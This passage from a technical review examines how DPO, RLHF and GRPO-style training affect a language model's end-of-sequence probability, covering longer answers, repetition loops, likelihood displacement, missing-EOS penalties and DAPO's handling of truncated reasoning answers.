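Choosing shorter responses in the first place may work better. The Marco-o1 v2 developers trained with DPO on long, medium or short reasoning texts for the same questions. The share of ineffective outputs fell from 32.3% with the long texts to 1.9% with the short ones in Chinese instruction-following tasks, and from 28.4% to 16.2% on the MATH benchmark. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the share rose from 51.7% to 60.0%, so short examples may not suit problems that need long reasoning.

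### Stopping probability, measured directly

The studies of R-DPO, SamPO, LD-DPO and SimPO measure success mainly by answer length and quality. Length alone can't show why answers got longer. The model may have become less likely to stop after a complete answer, or it may write more elaborate answers and still stop promptly when they are complete.

Liu, Liu and Cohan measured the EOS probability directly in their work on reference models. They compared the probabilities that a Mistral 7B model gave to tokens in held-out UltraFeedback responses before and after DPO. Among the tokens with the largest changes, counting only those that occurred at least 100 times, EOS lost the most probability on average. A smaller β produced a larger drop and generally longer outputs. At the best-performing β, 0.01, answers averaged 359 tokens, up from 205 after SFT.

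They also trained a version with summed log-probabilities and no reference model. Its answers averaged 745 tokens, and its EOS probabilities were more extreme, which fits Meng and colleagues' warning about unaveraged sums. DPO produced a larger gap between the EOS probabilities after chosen and rejected responses than this version did, as we would expect if DPO teaches a model to stop after good answers and continue after bad ones.

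So at least part of the added length comes with a weaker tendency to stop. It is unclear how widespread the weakening is, because an average of log-probabilities is sensitive to extreme cases. If EOS became 22,000 times less likely after 5% of the responses and didn't change after the rest, the average log-probability would still fall by 0.5. The measurements also cover only the ends of existing responses and leave out earlier sentence ends where a shorter answer could have stopped. Applying the same test to models trained with each remedy would show whether their answers are shorter because the stopping probability recovered or because the text before the EOS token changed.

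## Repeated text after DPO

A model whose answers grow longer after DPO usually still stops. Some DPO models instead repeat one string or phrase in a loop, even when the training metrics look excellent.

### Two reports from users

BramVanroy (2024) asked for help with a DPO-trained model on Hugging Face's site in January 2024. GPT-4 Turbo had written the chosen responses and a weaker model had written the rejected ones, so the two were easy to tell apart. The loss fell to 0.021 on the training pairs and 0.013 on the validation pairs. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher implicit reward, reached 0.995. But when generating text, the model often broke down after one or two tokens and wrote slashes and asterisks endlessly.

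The run used a Mistral-based model, one epoch and a β of 0.01. BramVanroy then lowered the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁷, dropped one of two datasets and cut the maximum length from 8,192 tokens to 2,048. These changes seemed to work at first, but some prompts still caused the loop. BramVanroy didn't report how many prompts did so, whether the model looped before DPO, or what happened to the probability of the chosen responses. One participant suspected that the model had been trained on stray markup in the chosen responses. Another had seen similar behavior in Mistral 7B with β above 0.5 or too many epochs, which doesn't match BramVanroy's settings.

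A second user fine-tuned a small T5 model to count how many times the word "the" appeared in a sentence and answer with one letter ("a" for zero, "b" for one, and so on). The model did this correctly until the user applied DPO, with the right letter as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response. It then answered some inputs with six or more identical letters in a row, and more training made this worse. The public t5-small model had the same problem.

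This comparison shows that the fault arises in the DPO stage, but not what causes it. The default learning rate in the user's script was 5 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times BramVanroy's original rate. It is also unclear whether the software added an EOS token to the one-letter responses.

The T5 model starts looping exactly where it should produce the EOS token, whereas BramVanroy's model broke down so early that ending the response there would also have been wrong.

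### Why the metrics looked good

Because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, as the code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* shows, two very different runs can end with the same loss (here with β at 0.1):

| | Log-probability of chosen response | Log-probability of rejected response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −120 | −130 | 0.693 |
| Run A | −110 | −180 | 0.0025 |
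| Run B | −150 | −220 | 0.0025 |

In run A, the log-probability of the chosen response rises by 10 nats and that of the rejected response falls by 50. In run B, they fall by 30 and 90. The gap grows by 60 nats in both runs, and both pairs count as correct for reward accuracy. But in run B the chosen response has become about ten trillion times less likely. The probability taken from both responses has moved to other texts, which don't appear in the DPO loss.

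High reward accuracy doesn't mean that the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* points out that DPO's training signal weakens once the model's log-probability gap between the two responses exceeds the reference model's, even if the rejected response is still more probable. Both metrics are also computed on finished responses from the dataset, so neither measures whether the model starts to loop when it continues its own text.

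BramVanroy's figures imply that the model had moved far from the reference model. With β at 0.01, an average loss of 0.013 requires the gap between the summed log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses to average at least 430. For two responses of 300 tokens, that is about 0.7 per token, enough to double or halve a token's probability. With β at 0.1, a gap of 43 would have given the same loss. Liu, Liu and Cohan also saw a model degenerate with β at 0.005. A small β combined with pairs that are easy to separate is therefore a plausible cause of the breakdown, although BramVanroy didn't test a larger β.

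### Why the chosen response can lose probability

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace the fall to what they call gradient entanglement. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, meaning the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and g_r the same for the rejected response. A small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by about

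chosen: C × ( |g_c|² − g_c · g_r )

rejected: C × ( g_c · g_r − |g_r|² )

where C is positive. Suppose |g_c|² is 1, |g_r|² is 4 and the product g_c · g_r is 1.5. The chosen response then loses 0.5C and the rejected one 2.5C, so the gap grows while both fall. On the TL;DR summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that DPO did tend to lower both.

The overlap comes largely from tokens that both responses share. Yuan and colleagues analyze a pair of responses that differ in only one token. In their simplified model, one DPO step raises the probability of the differing token in the chosen response and lowers the probability of every shared token after it. They assume that the model predicts those later tokens at least as well after the chosen token as after the rejected one.

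An EOS token at the end of both responses is a shared token of this kind, so the result agrees with the net push derived for Llama 3, p_rejected − p_chosen, which is negative under the same assumption. If the T5 user's pairs had EOS tokens, they fit the set-up almost exactly, because the two responses differ in one letter and EOS follows it. DPO would then make the model less likely to stop after the correct letter. If the software left out the EOS tokens, another possible explanation is that raising the probability of "a" at the first position also raised it at the second.

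Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of shared text by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response's log-probability rose when the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". However, the measured gradients in the last two cases still met the condition for a rise, which Yuan and colleagues suggest is because their approximation is too loose. The experiment is therefore better evidence that shared endings lower the log-probability than that the exact formula is correct.

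DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response, an effect called likelihood displacement, even when the two responses don't share an ending. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained three models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs, while variants such as "yes" became more likely. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes".

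Yuan and colleagues prove the opposite for one-token responses, but they assume that training changes only the last layer and that the model initially spreads its probability over several tokens. Razin and colleagues' models initially gave the chosen token fairly high probability, and their analysis also allows the model's internal representation of the prompt to change.

The displaced probability can also go to fluent text, so likelihood displacement alone doesn't predict that a model will loop. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

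### When both responses fall and the model improves

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of decline under DPO: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into suppressing that response, and probability disperses to responses outside the dataset. Yan and colleagues show all three in a toy network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses first gain probability, then lose it as responses outside the dataset gain. Yan and colleagues say that the toy network exaggerates the effect. It also trains on the same pairs for up to 2,000 epochs, whereas real DPO runs often last only one.

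Yan and colleagues' derivation compares how steeply the loss changes with each response's probability. It has the same weakness as the similar argument about length by Liu, Bai and colleagues. In their appendix, Yan and colleagues themselves find that the gradients for single tokens are of similar size in both responses.

Their experiments with real models are more informative. They trained Baichuan2-33B on mathematics problems, using responses either from the model itself or from outside (the dataset's solutions for chosen responses, a Qwen model for rejected ones). The table gives the average log-probability per token before and after DPO, and the share of test answers that earned full marks, which was 44.5% before DPO.

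| Source of chosen / rejected responses | Chosen | Rejected | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model / model | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 | 47.5% |
| Outside / model | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 | 44.2% |
| Model / outside | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 | 44.5% |
| Outside / outside | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 | 46.6% |

The first run was the only one in which both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely, and it also produced the best model. The same was true of the 13B version. A small fall in the chosen response's probability is therefore a poor warning sign.

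*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts a simple argument, based on KL divergence, that DPO inevitably causes such a fall in the chosen response's likelihood. Averaged over text sampled from the reference model, the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's equals the negative of the KL divergence between the two models, so it can't be positive. If both responses come from the reference model, their average log-probability therefore has to fall, roughly speaking, as soon as the model changes. The fall isn't inevitable with other data, since the chosen responses gained probability in the other three runs.

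### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer the most direct link to repetition. It rests on the effect already described for Llama 3, that pushing one token down mostly benefits the most likely alternative, which they call the squeezing effect. Suppose the rejected response continues after a full stop with an unlikely word. The table shows one large downward step on that word, in which every other token's logit rises by twice its probability:

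| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| EOS | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| "It" | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| The rejected response's word | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The rejected word had a probability of only 0.01, yet the probability of "The" rose by 0.15, with most of the increase coming from EOS. The model becomes less likely to stop, although the update does not target EOS. If EOS had been the most likely token, its probability would have risen instead. Squeezing should therefore make stopping more reliable where EOS is already the most likely token and less reliable where it is the second most likely.

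Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets. They tracked several kinds of response to 500 prompts, including paraphrases of both responses in the pair. All of these responses became less likely during DPO. They also fed the model the chosen response and recorded the probability of its most likely next token at each position. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, faster than the log-probability of the chosen response had risen during SFT, from −130 to −90.

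So the distribution became much more concentrated. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this makes repeated phrases easier to sample, but they don't count repetitions, and the study of repetition they cite is from 2020, before DPO existed. They also measured the distribution along the text of the chosen response, so their results don't show what happens once a model has begun to repeat itself.

The squeezing effect is strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely, as it often is when another model wrote it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also process images, makes a related argument about "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the push against the rejected response can remain disproportionately large. BramVanroy's pairs match this description.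 The T5 user's pairs are closer to those of Yuan and colleagues, in which the responses are nearly identical, so the two loops may well have different causes.

### Why a loop keeps going

Preference data rarely contains an answer that repeats a sentence five times and then ends, so neither SFT nor DPO trains the EOS token in that context. Its probability there depends on how the model generalizes from ordinary text. A model could stop with a probability of 0.99 after every complete answer and still get stuck repeating a phrase. If its probability of stopping after each copy is 0.01, the output has a 37% chance of continuing past 100 copies.

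Masking the EOS token, or balancing its two terms in the DPO loss, doesn't reliably end such a loop. Developers can instead include loops in the training data as rejected responses, as in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025).

Entering a loop and failing to leave it are separate faults, but they can occur together. Lai and colleagues' conversation model, for example, became both more repetitive and less likely to stop after complete answers. To tell the two faults apart, a developer can measure the EOS probability after a complete answer and again after several copies of the answer's last sentence. If the probability is normal after the answer but very low after the copies, a mask or a stronger EOS term is unlikely to help.

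### Holding up the chosen response

DPO-Positive penalizes the model if the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Let R_c be the chosen response's summed log-ratio and m, as before, β times the difference between the two summed log-ratios. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss is

loss = −log σ( m − λ × max(0, −R_c) )

With λ at 1, run A from the earlier example keeps its loss of 0.0025 because its chosen response gained probability. In run B, R_c is −30, so the loss rises to 24. While the penalty is active, the update weights the chosen response's gradient by β + λ and the rejected response's gradient by β. With β at 0.1, the chosen response loses probability only if the overlap g_c · g_r exceeds 11 times |g_c|².

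Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the TL;DR data with ten methods. The chosen response's log-probability rose consistently with DPO-Positive and with three methods that add a likelihood term, as Meta did for Llama 3. It tended to fall with DPO and R-DPO. This shows that DPO-Positive's penalty does what its formula implies, but the comparison doesn't cover loops or stopping.

DPO-Positive also protects only the total log-probability of the preferred response. If the EOS probability collapses but the probabilities of other tokens rise enough to offset the drop, the penalty stays at zero. The penalty has no direct effect on the probability of text outside the preference pair, such as a row of asterisks.

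In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, removing the pairs most likely to cause displacement worked better than adding an SFT term. They score each pair by summing the model's internal vectors over each response, taking the dot product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. This filter suits near-identical pairs like the T5 user's, but removing them would have left that user with almost no data.

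Other remedies weaken the push against the rejected response. Yan and colleagues use a smaller β for the rejected response (0.08) than for the chosen one (0.1). This raised the score on one mathematics test from 29.9% to 30.1% and on another from 80.2% to 81.2%, gains too small to mean much. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to the directions where the loss has the highest curvature, and uses an optimizer that avoids them. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* penalizes the reference model's greedy answer whenever the model being trained assigns a lower probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one. Its method is abbreviated DPOP, as is DPO-Positive.

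Ren and Sutherland address this by including the rejected responses in SFT, so that they are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a conventionally trained model before DPO and 69% after both had four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, it won 60% after DPO. Its most likely outputs also gained probability more slowly during DPO. If the rejected responses are complete, this SFT stage also trains the model to stop after them, which weakens DPO's initial push against those EOS tokens.

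## The missing-EOS penalty in RLHF

Unlike DPO, RLHF trains the model on answers it has just sampled, and some of these reach the length limit without an EOS token. The trainer still has to give them a reward. A common solution is the missing-EOS penalty, or EOS trick, which either gives these answers a fixed low reward or subtracts from their reward.

### From a Reddit post to a reward

The best-documented case is the OpenAI summarizer that Huang and colleagues rebuilt. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used RLHF with PPO to train the original model to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens.

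Huang and colleagues noticed that summaries from OpenAI's original model always stayed under 48 tokens and ended with EOS. They suspect that training worked like this:

1. The model samples exactly 48 tokens, continuing even if it produces EOS earlier.
2. The code replaces everything after the first EOS token with padding.
3. The reward model processes the post and the summary, and its output at the EOS token becomes the score.
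4. If the 48 tokens contain no EOS, the score is −1.

Their own version samples 53 tokens, because their tokenizer splits the same summaries into more pieces.

The −1 penalty is the least certain step. Huang and colleagues infer it from a 2019 OpenAI project, in which Ziegler and colleagues cut each continuation at a period between tokens 16 and 24 and gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without one. In an earlier write-up, Huang and colleagues also described the 2020 code differently, saying that sampling stops at EOS and that the code reads the score one position before it. Stopping at EOS only saves computing time, since padding would overwrite any later tokens anyway. The position of the score matters more, because a score read before EOS can't reward the model for stopping, so only the −1 would encourage stopping in that version.

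According to *Back to Basics* (2024), RLHF developers attach the reward model's score to the EOS token alone. The other tokens carry only the penalty for drifting from the reference model. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) describes a design that instead rewarded each token. Almost every token earned a reward of zero or more and EOS earned no distinctive reward, so the model collected more reward by writing more, and its answers grew uncontrollably. Giving a single reward for the whole answer at the EOS token solved this.

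### Why a truncated summary has no valid score

A reward model produces a score at every position, but its training loss uses only the score at EOS, so training sets no target for the scores at other positions.

The code published by vwxyzjn returns the reward model's score at the token just before the first padding token. If a summary fills all the available positions, there is no padding, but the code still returns the score at the last sampled token. That score is correct if the token is EOS and meaningless otherwise.

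Huang and colleagues found that the reward model's scores before EOS were almost always negative. In the summary mentioned earlier, the score is 0.65 at EOS and 0.24 at the final question mark, but it falls as low as −7.04 before that. A truncated summary would therefore often score low even without the missing-EOS penalty. But PPO optimizes for high scores, and this summary would lose only 0.41 if it were cut off just after the question mark.

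### How low the constant has to be

Suppose the model has written 39 tokens and reached the end of a sentence. If it produces EOS as token 40, the reward model gives the summary a score s. If it continues, it has a 30% chance of finishing a longer summary within the limit, which scores 0.3 more. Otherwise it runs past token 48 and gets the constant c. The expected reward for continuing is then

0.3 × (s + 0.3) + 0.7 × c

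| Score for stopping at token 40 | Continuing, c = −1 | Continuing, c = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.16 | −6.46 |
| 0 | −0.61 | −6.91 |
| −3.4 | −1.63 | −7.93 |

With the constant at −1, stopping is better in the first two rows. In the third, continuing is better by almost 1.8 points, so the penalty rewards the model for running on. Stopping pays only if c is below s − 0.13. More generally, if q is the chance of finishing in time and d the gain from the longer summary, c has to be below

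s − d × q / (1 − q)

The example omits the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is small here. If training has cut the probability of stopping at a sentence end from 0.9 to 0.1, the penalty for continuing is only 0.05 × log 9, or about 0.11, with the coefficient of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used.

Whether a score of −1 is low enough depends on where the reward model's zero is, which its training loss doesn't determine. The loss depends only on the difference between two summaries' scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The difference between two scores is the predicted log-odds that people prefer one summary to the other, so a score of −1 is a mild penalty, equivalent to predicting that the truncated summary would lose to an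 average reference summary about 73% of the time. In the 2019 project, the scores of ordinary samples had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before reinforcement learning began. If they were normally distributed, about 16% of them were below −1.

The third row of the table uses a real score. Huang and colleagues print outputs for two posts from their 1B models, scored by their 6.9B reward model:

| Source of the summary | First post | Second post |
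|---|---|---|
| Base model (breaks off unfinished) | −6.72 | −7.42 |
| SFT model | −3.42 | −3.99 |
| Human reference | −1.66 | 1.34 |
| PPO model | 2.87 | 1.33 |

Replacing the base model's scores with −1 would rank its unfinished rambling above both finished SFT summaries and one of the human references. For these posts, the penalty would have favored unfinished summaries over finished ones at the start of PPO. Two posts are a tiny sample, and the reward model that scored them is larger than the one used to train the 1B models. But they show that a constant below the average score of the reference summaries can still be above the scores of the model's initial outputs.

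Yet the final models learned to stop. SFT on short summaries had probably made truncation rare before PPO began, so few samples received the constant score of −1. Once PPO had raised the scores of finished summaries to levels like those in the last row, −1 was well below them, so the penalty discouraged truncation.

### A much lower constant, or a deduction

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a much lower constant, giving −10 as an example, to train a general chat model, Tülu 2 13B, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. They did not normalize their reward models, whose output ranges can differ greatly, so −1 might have fallen among ordinary scores. A penalty of −10 is much more likely to be below the whole range, though they don't give this as their reason.

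A very low constant makes it harder for the model to learn which finished answers are better. Ivison and colleagues rescale the advantages in each batch (the amounts by which results exceed or fall short of expectations) to a common spread. Suppose finished answers have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of samples are truncated. With a constant of −10, the standard deviation of the batch rises to about 3.1, and dividing by it shrinks the differences between finished answers to about a third. With a constant of −1, the standard deviation stays at about 1. If only 1% of samples are truncated, a constant of −10 still shrinks the differences by about 30%. These figures treat each answer as a single action and ignore the value model.

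TRL subtracts a constant instead of replacing the score. According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the setting missing_eos_penalty must be positive and is off by default, although Hugging Face recommends using it and sets it to 1.0 in its examples. This table applies the three rules to the summary whose scores Huang and colleagues print, cutting it off at different points:

| Summary ends with | Reward model's output | Fixed −1 | Fixed −10 | Deduction of 1 |
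|---|---|---|---|---|
| "leave me alone?" and EOS | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| "leave me alone?" | 0.24 | −1 | −10 | −0.76 |
| "leave me alone" | −1.83 | −1 | −10 | −2.83 |
| "leave me" | −3.93 | −1 | −10 | −4.93 |

A deduction works the same wherever the reward model's zero lies, so it needs no normalization. In this example, it also penalizes truncation in mid-sentence more heavily than a fixed −1 does. But it only lowers the reward model's meaningless score for truncated text instead of replacing it. If the reward model gives a truncated summary 5.5, the deduction leaves 4.5, which is still higher than a finished summary's 3.9. Scores of this size do occur, as two finished summaries in Hugging Face's training log have 3.9 and 6.8. A fixed constant gives every truncated sample the same reward, so the model can't gain anything by making truncated text look better.

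### What the penalty can and cannot teach

In the basic policy gradient, which PPO refines, the expected push on the EOS logit at token 40 is proportional to

h × (1 − h) × (reward for stopping − expected reward for continuing)

where h is the stopping probability at that point. The first two factors multiply to 0.25 when h is 0.5, but to only 0.001 when h is 0.001. The penalty can therefore strengthen a habit of stopping that SFT has established, but does little for a model that almost never stops. If every sample is truncated, a fixed constant gives no signal at all. All samples get the same reward, so none does better than expected.

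The penalty's effect also depends on the length limit, because PPO usually passes an unexpected reward back to earlier tokens with a weight that falls by 5% per token. Stiennon's and Ivison's groups both use this setting. In a 48-token summary, the decision not to stop at token 40 receives 66% of an unexpected reward at the end, but in a 1,024-token sample, a decision at token 400 receives about one part in 10¹⁴. In the longer sample, the penalty can affect that decision only if the value model has learned that text continuing past a complete answer tends to receive a low reward.

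The penalty that Huang and colleagues say encourages concise summaries does so only at the length limit. Summaries of 30 and 47 tokens both avoid it, and if people prefer more detail, the longer one scores higher. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models tended to write summaries near the upper end of the allowed length. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the 6.7B model's summaries to the human references by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over SFT.

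Huang and colleagues likewise found that PPO summaries were generally longer than SFT summaries, but the PPO summaries won more often at every relative length. Rescaling the rewards in each batch shortened the PPO summaries and lowered their win rate with the GPT judge, but at equal lengths they did about as well as before.

None of these groups reports a comparison of training with and without the penalty, so its effect on how often models stop is unmeasured. Hugging Face trained a 1B summarizer with a penalty of 1.0, and a GPT-4o mini judge preferred its summaries 64.7% of the time, versus 33.0% for the SFT model. Training can therefore succeed with the penalty, but there was no control run without it. Ivison and colleagues list several other open-source PPO implementations, including AlpacaFarm, none of which uses the penalty, so it isn't essential.

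TRL logs the number of EOS tokens the model generates, which would make such a comparison easy, but one sample can contribute several EOS tokens if the trainer keeps sampling after the first, as in the procedure described above. Counting samples with at least one EOS would be safer.

The penalty is also the same for a runaway answer and a good one that needs more tokens. This hardly matters for summaries, but it becomes a serious problem with long reasoning.

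### When the learned stop comes too early

Image captioning models can have the opposite problem and stop too early. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, studied three models that could describe an image in detail but wrote captions of about ten words. They attribute this to a bias towards EOS learned from training on short captions.

"Bias" is a debatable word for this, because these models had trained on MS COCO, a dataset of short captions, and had correctly learned when those captions end. Stopping there is a fault only because users now want longer captions.

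The remedy takes captions generated by the model and trains it only to lower the log-probability of the EOS token that ended each one. It uses no reward model or examples of longer captions. DPO also lowers the probability of EOS, with nothing to counteract the decrease, when truncation removes the EOS token from the chosen response, but here the effect is deliberate. The loss does not provide a stopping point for training.

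Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva therefore kept the changes small. They trained only the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, and ended training when captions reached 60 tokens, the most their GPU could hold. Higher learning rates made the models degenerate.

They also tried forbidding EOS during generation. The table shows results on DCI, which has 7,805 images with detailed reference captions. Each cell gives the value for the original model, then with EOS forbidden, then after the EOS training. Length is probably in words. GPT-4 rated coherence from 1 to 5, and CAPTURE measures how well the objects, attributes and relations in a caption match the references.

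| Model | Average length | Coherence | CAPTURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 OPT | 12.0 / 41.6 / 34.0 | 3.10 / 2.14 / 2.41 | 35.4 / 43.5 / 44.2 |
| BLIP-2 T5 | 10.1 / 31.1 / 39.0 | 3.03 / 2.17 / 3.51 | 34.6 / 40.9 / 46.5 |
| PaliGemma | 10.3 / 33.7 / 22.8 | 3.42 / 2.02 / 3.41 | 35.0 / 40.7 / 43.8 |

Forbidding EOS made captions three times as long, mostly because the models couldn't stop after finishing one short caption and added others. After training, the extra details appeared throughout the caption, and two of the three models were at least as coherent as before.

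BLIP-2 OPT became less coherent, perhaps because of a mismatched end token. The captioning model ends its captions with a newline, but the language model inside it originally learned a different EOS token. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva suggest that the longer captions therefore made poor use of what the language model had learned about ending a text.

The longer captions also contained more errors. On COCO images, BLIP-2 T5 mentioned 60.8% of the objects in the reference captions, up from 43.8%, but its score for objects missing from the references rose from 2.4 to 7.3. That score overstates the errors somewhat, because short reference captions leave out many objects that are in the picture. Further training led to more invented details and repetition, so Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva recommend keeping it brief and following it with SFT on detailed captions if any are available.

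The method's mechanism is less clear. In BLIP-2 T5, the EOS probability fell, rose substantially and then fell again, and the captions lengthened sharply only about three-quarters of the way through training. If Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva measured this probability where the model's own captions ended, the rise may simply mean that the model had begun to write longer captions with clear endings. They offer no simple explanation for the pattern.

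An older penalty, from *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient* (2017), gives an EOS token a reward of −1 if it comes before the output reaches the length of the reference text, and 0 after that. The penalty therefore stops encouraging longer outputs once they reach a suitable length, but the method needs a reference for every example.

Training a model directly to emit EOS can also reduce its accuracy. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), an 8B model was trained with a loss that raised the EOS probability right after a correct final answer. Its answers were 2,979 tokens shorter than with a comparison method, but its accuracy was 4.65 percentage points lower.

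## Truncated answers in reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they state a result, and some answers cut off at the length limit would have been correct if the model had been allowed to continue. Developers disagree about whether training should penalize truncated answers or ignore them. Much of the dispute concerns DAPO, a variant of GRPO that ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in March 2025.

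### Why punishing truncation adds noise

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. Instead of a reward model, they used a program that compared the final result with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for anything else. By default, they penalized truncated answers.

In GRPO, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two answers contain the same correct derivation, but one includes a longer check and reaches the length limit just before stating the result. Training on the complete answer makes the derivation more likely, while training on the truncated one makes it less likely. Yu and colleagues call this reward noise. It should be worst on hard problems, which need the longest reasoning.

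In *ESPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B reasoning model with PPO and deliberately cut off some of its answers during training, scoring each of them as a failure. When they cut off answers at random, the model solved 42.4% of the problems in AIME 2024, compared with 45.25% for ordinary PPO. When they cut off only answers that had strayed far from the model's own most probable tokens while the value model expected little reward, it solved 46.28%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so these gaps amount to about one problem or less, but they fit the idea that a penalty for truncation can help or hurt depending on which answers it applies to.

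### DAPO's two remedies

Yu and colleagues first tried overlong filtering, which leaves truncated answers out of the loss. They report that this made training much more stable and raised accuracy.

They also proposed a soft penalty that grows as an answer approaches the limit. With their settings, the penalty for an answer of L tokens is

0, if L is at most 16,384

(16,384 − L) / 4,096, if L is between 16,384 and 20,480

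−1, if L is greater than 20,480

Generation stops at 20,480 tokens. An answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty interval, so its penalty is (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096, or −0.5. The trainer adds this to the reward for correctness, so a correct answer of that length gets a total of 0.5 and a wrong one gets −1.5. A truncated answer without a result gets −2.

Unlike the missing-EOS penalty, the soft penalty also applies to complete answers, so it encourages the model to finish before it reaches the limit. The penalty is small enough that a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, even if the wrong one is shorter. A correct answer that ends just before the limit still gets about 0, while a short wrong answer gets −1.

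Yu and colleagues added their techniques one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024. The published table suggests that the best model used both filtering and the soft penalty. But according to verl's *Recipe*, a page from the training library that they built on, most of the experiments, including the best one, ran without filtering because it overlapped with the soft penalty. The library's version of DAPO therefore omits the filter, and verl lists scores for its own reproduction runs:

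| Technique added | AIME 2024, as published | AIME 2024, verl's runs without filtering |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30% | – |
| Overlong filtering | 36% | – |
| Higher upper limit on probability changes | 38% | – |
| Soft penalty | 41% | 44% |
| Averaging the loss over all tokens | 42% | 50% |
| Skipping problems with only correct or only wrong answers | 50% | 52% |

Filtering added six points to plain GRPO, the second-largest gain in the published column. But verl's runs matched or beat the published scores without filtering, so it may add little once the soft penalty is in place. This is only weak evidence that filtering does harm, because the two sets of runs may differ in other ways.

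If a trainer uses both filtering and the soft penalty, filtering also removes most of the penalty's effect on truncated answers. The extra −1 still lowers the group's average reward, but it no longer makes the tokens in the truncated answers less likely.

### Four answers to one problem

Suppose the model samples four answers to the same problem under DAPO's limits. The table shows each answer's advantage, first with a reward of −1 for truncation, then with filtering, then with the soft penalty and no filter.

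| Answer | Length (tokens) | Penalize | Filter | Soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6,000 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.15 |
| Correct | 18,432 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.73 |
| Wrong | 8,000 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.52 |
| Truncated, no result | 20,480 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.36 |

The plain penalty treats the truncated answer the same as the wrong one. The soft penalty discourages truncation most and favours the shorter of the two correct answers, but it halves the push against the short wrong answer. With filtering, training has no direct effect on the truncated answer.

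kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, a 2026 blog post, objects to that zero. A rollout is a sampled answer. Masking an unwanted one creates no pressure against it, kalomaze argues, so the model never learns to avoid it. Users will still meet such answers, because nothing filters them out after training. kalomaze also points out that DAPO calculates the advantages before it masks anything. The truncated answer therefore still lowers the group's average, even though training otherwise proceeds as if it had never happened.

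The formula largely supports this argument, though filtering leaves some pressure to finish. Let t be the share of answers that are truncated, and d the gap between the average rewards of complete and truncated answers. Before the division by the standard deviation, the plain penalty gives complete answers an average advantage of t × d and truncated ones −(1 − t) × d, a difference of d. Filtering raises the truncated answers' advantage to zero, which reduces the difference to t × d. In the example, it falls from 4/3 to 1/3. If 2% of answers are truncated, filtering leaves a fiftieth of the original pressure to finish.

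The remaining pressure to finish comes entirely from including the masked answer in the group average, which kalomaze criticizes. If the trainer calculated the average from only the complete answers, their advantages would average zero and this pressure would disappear.

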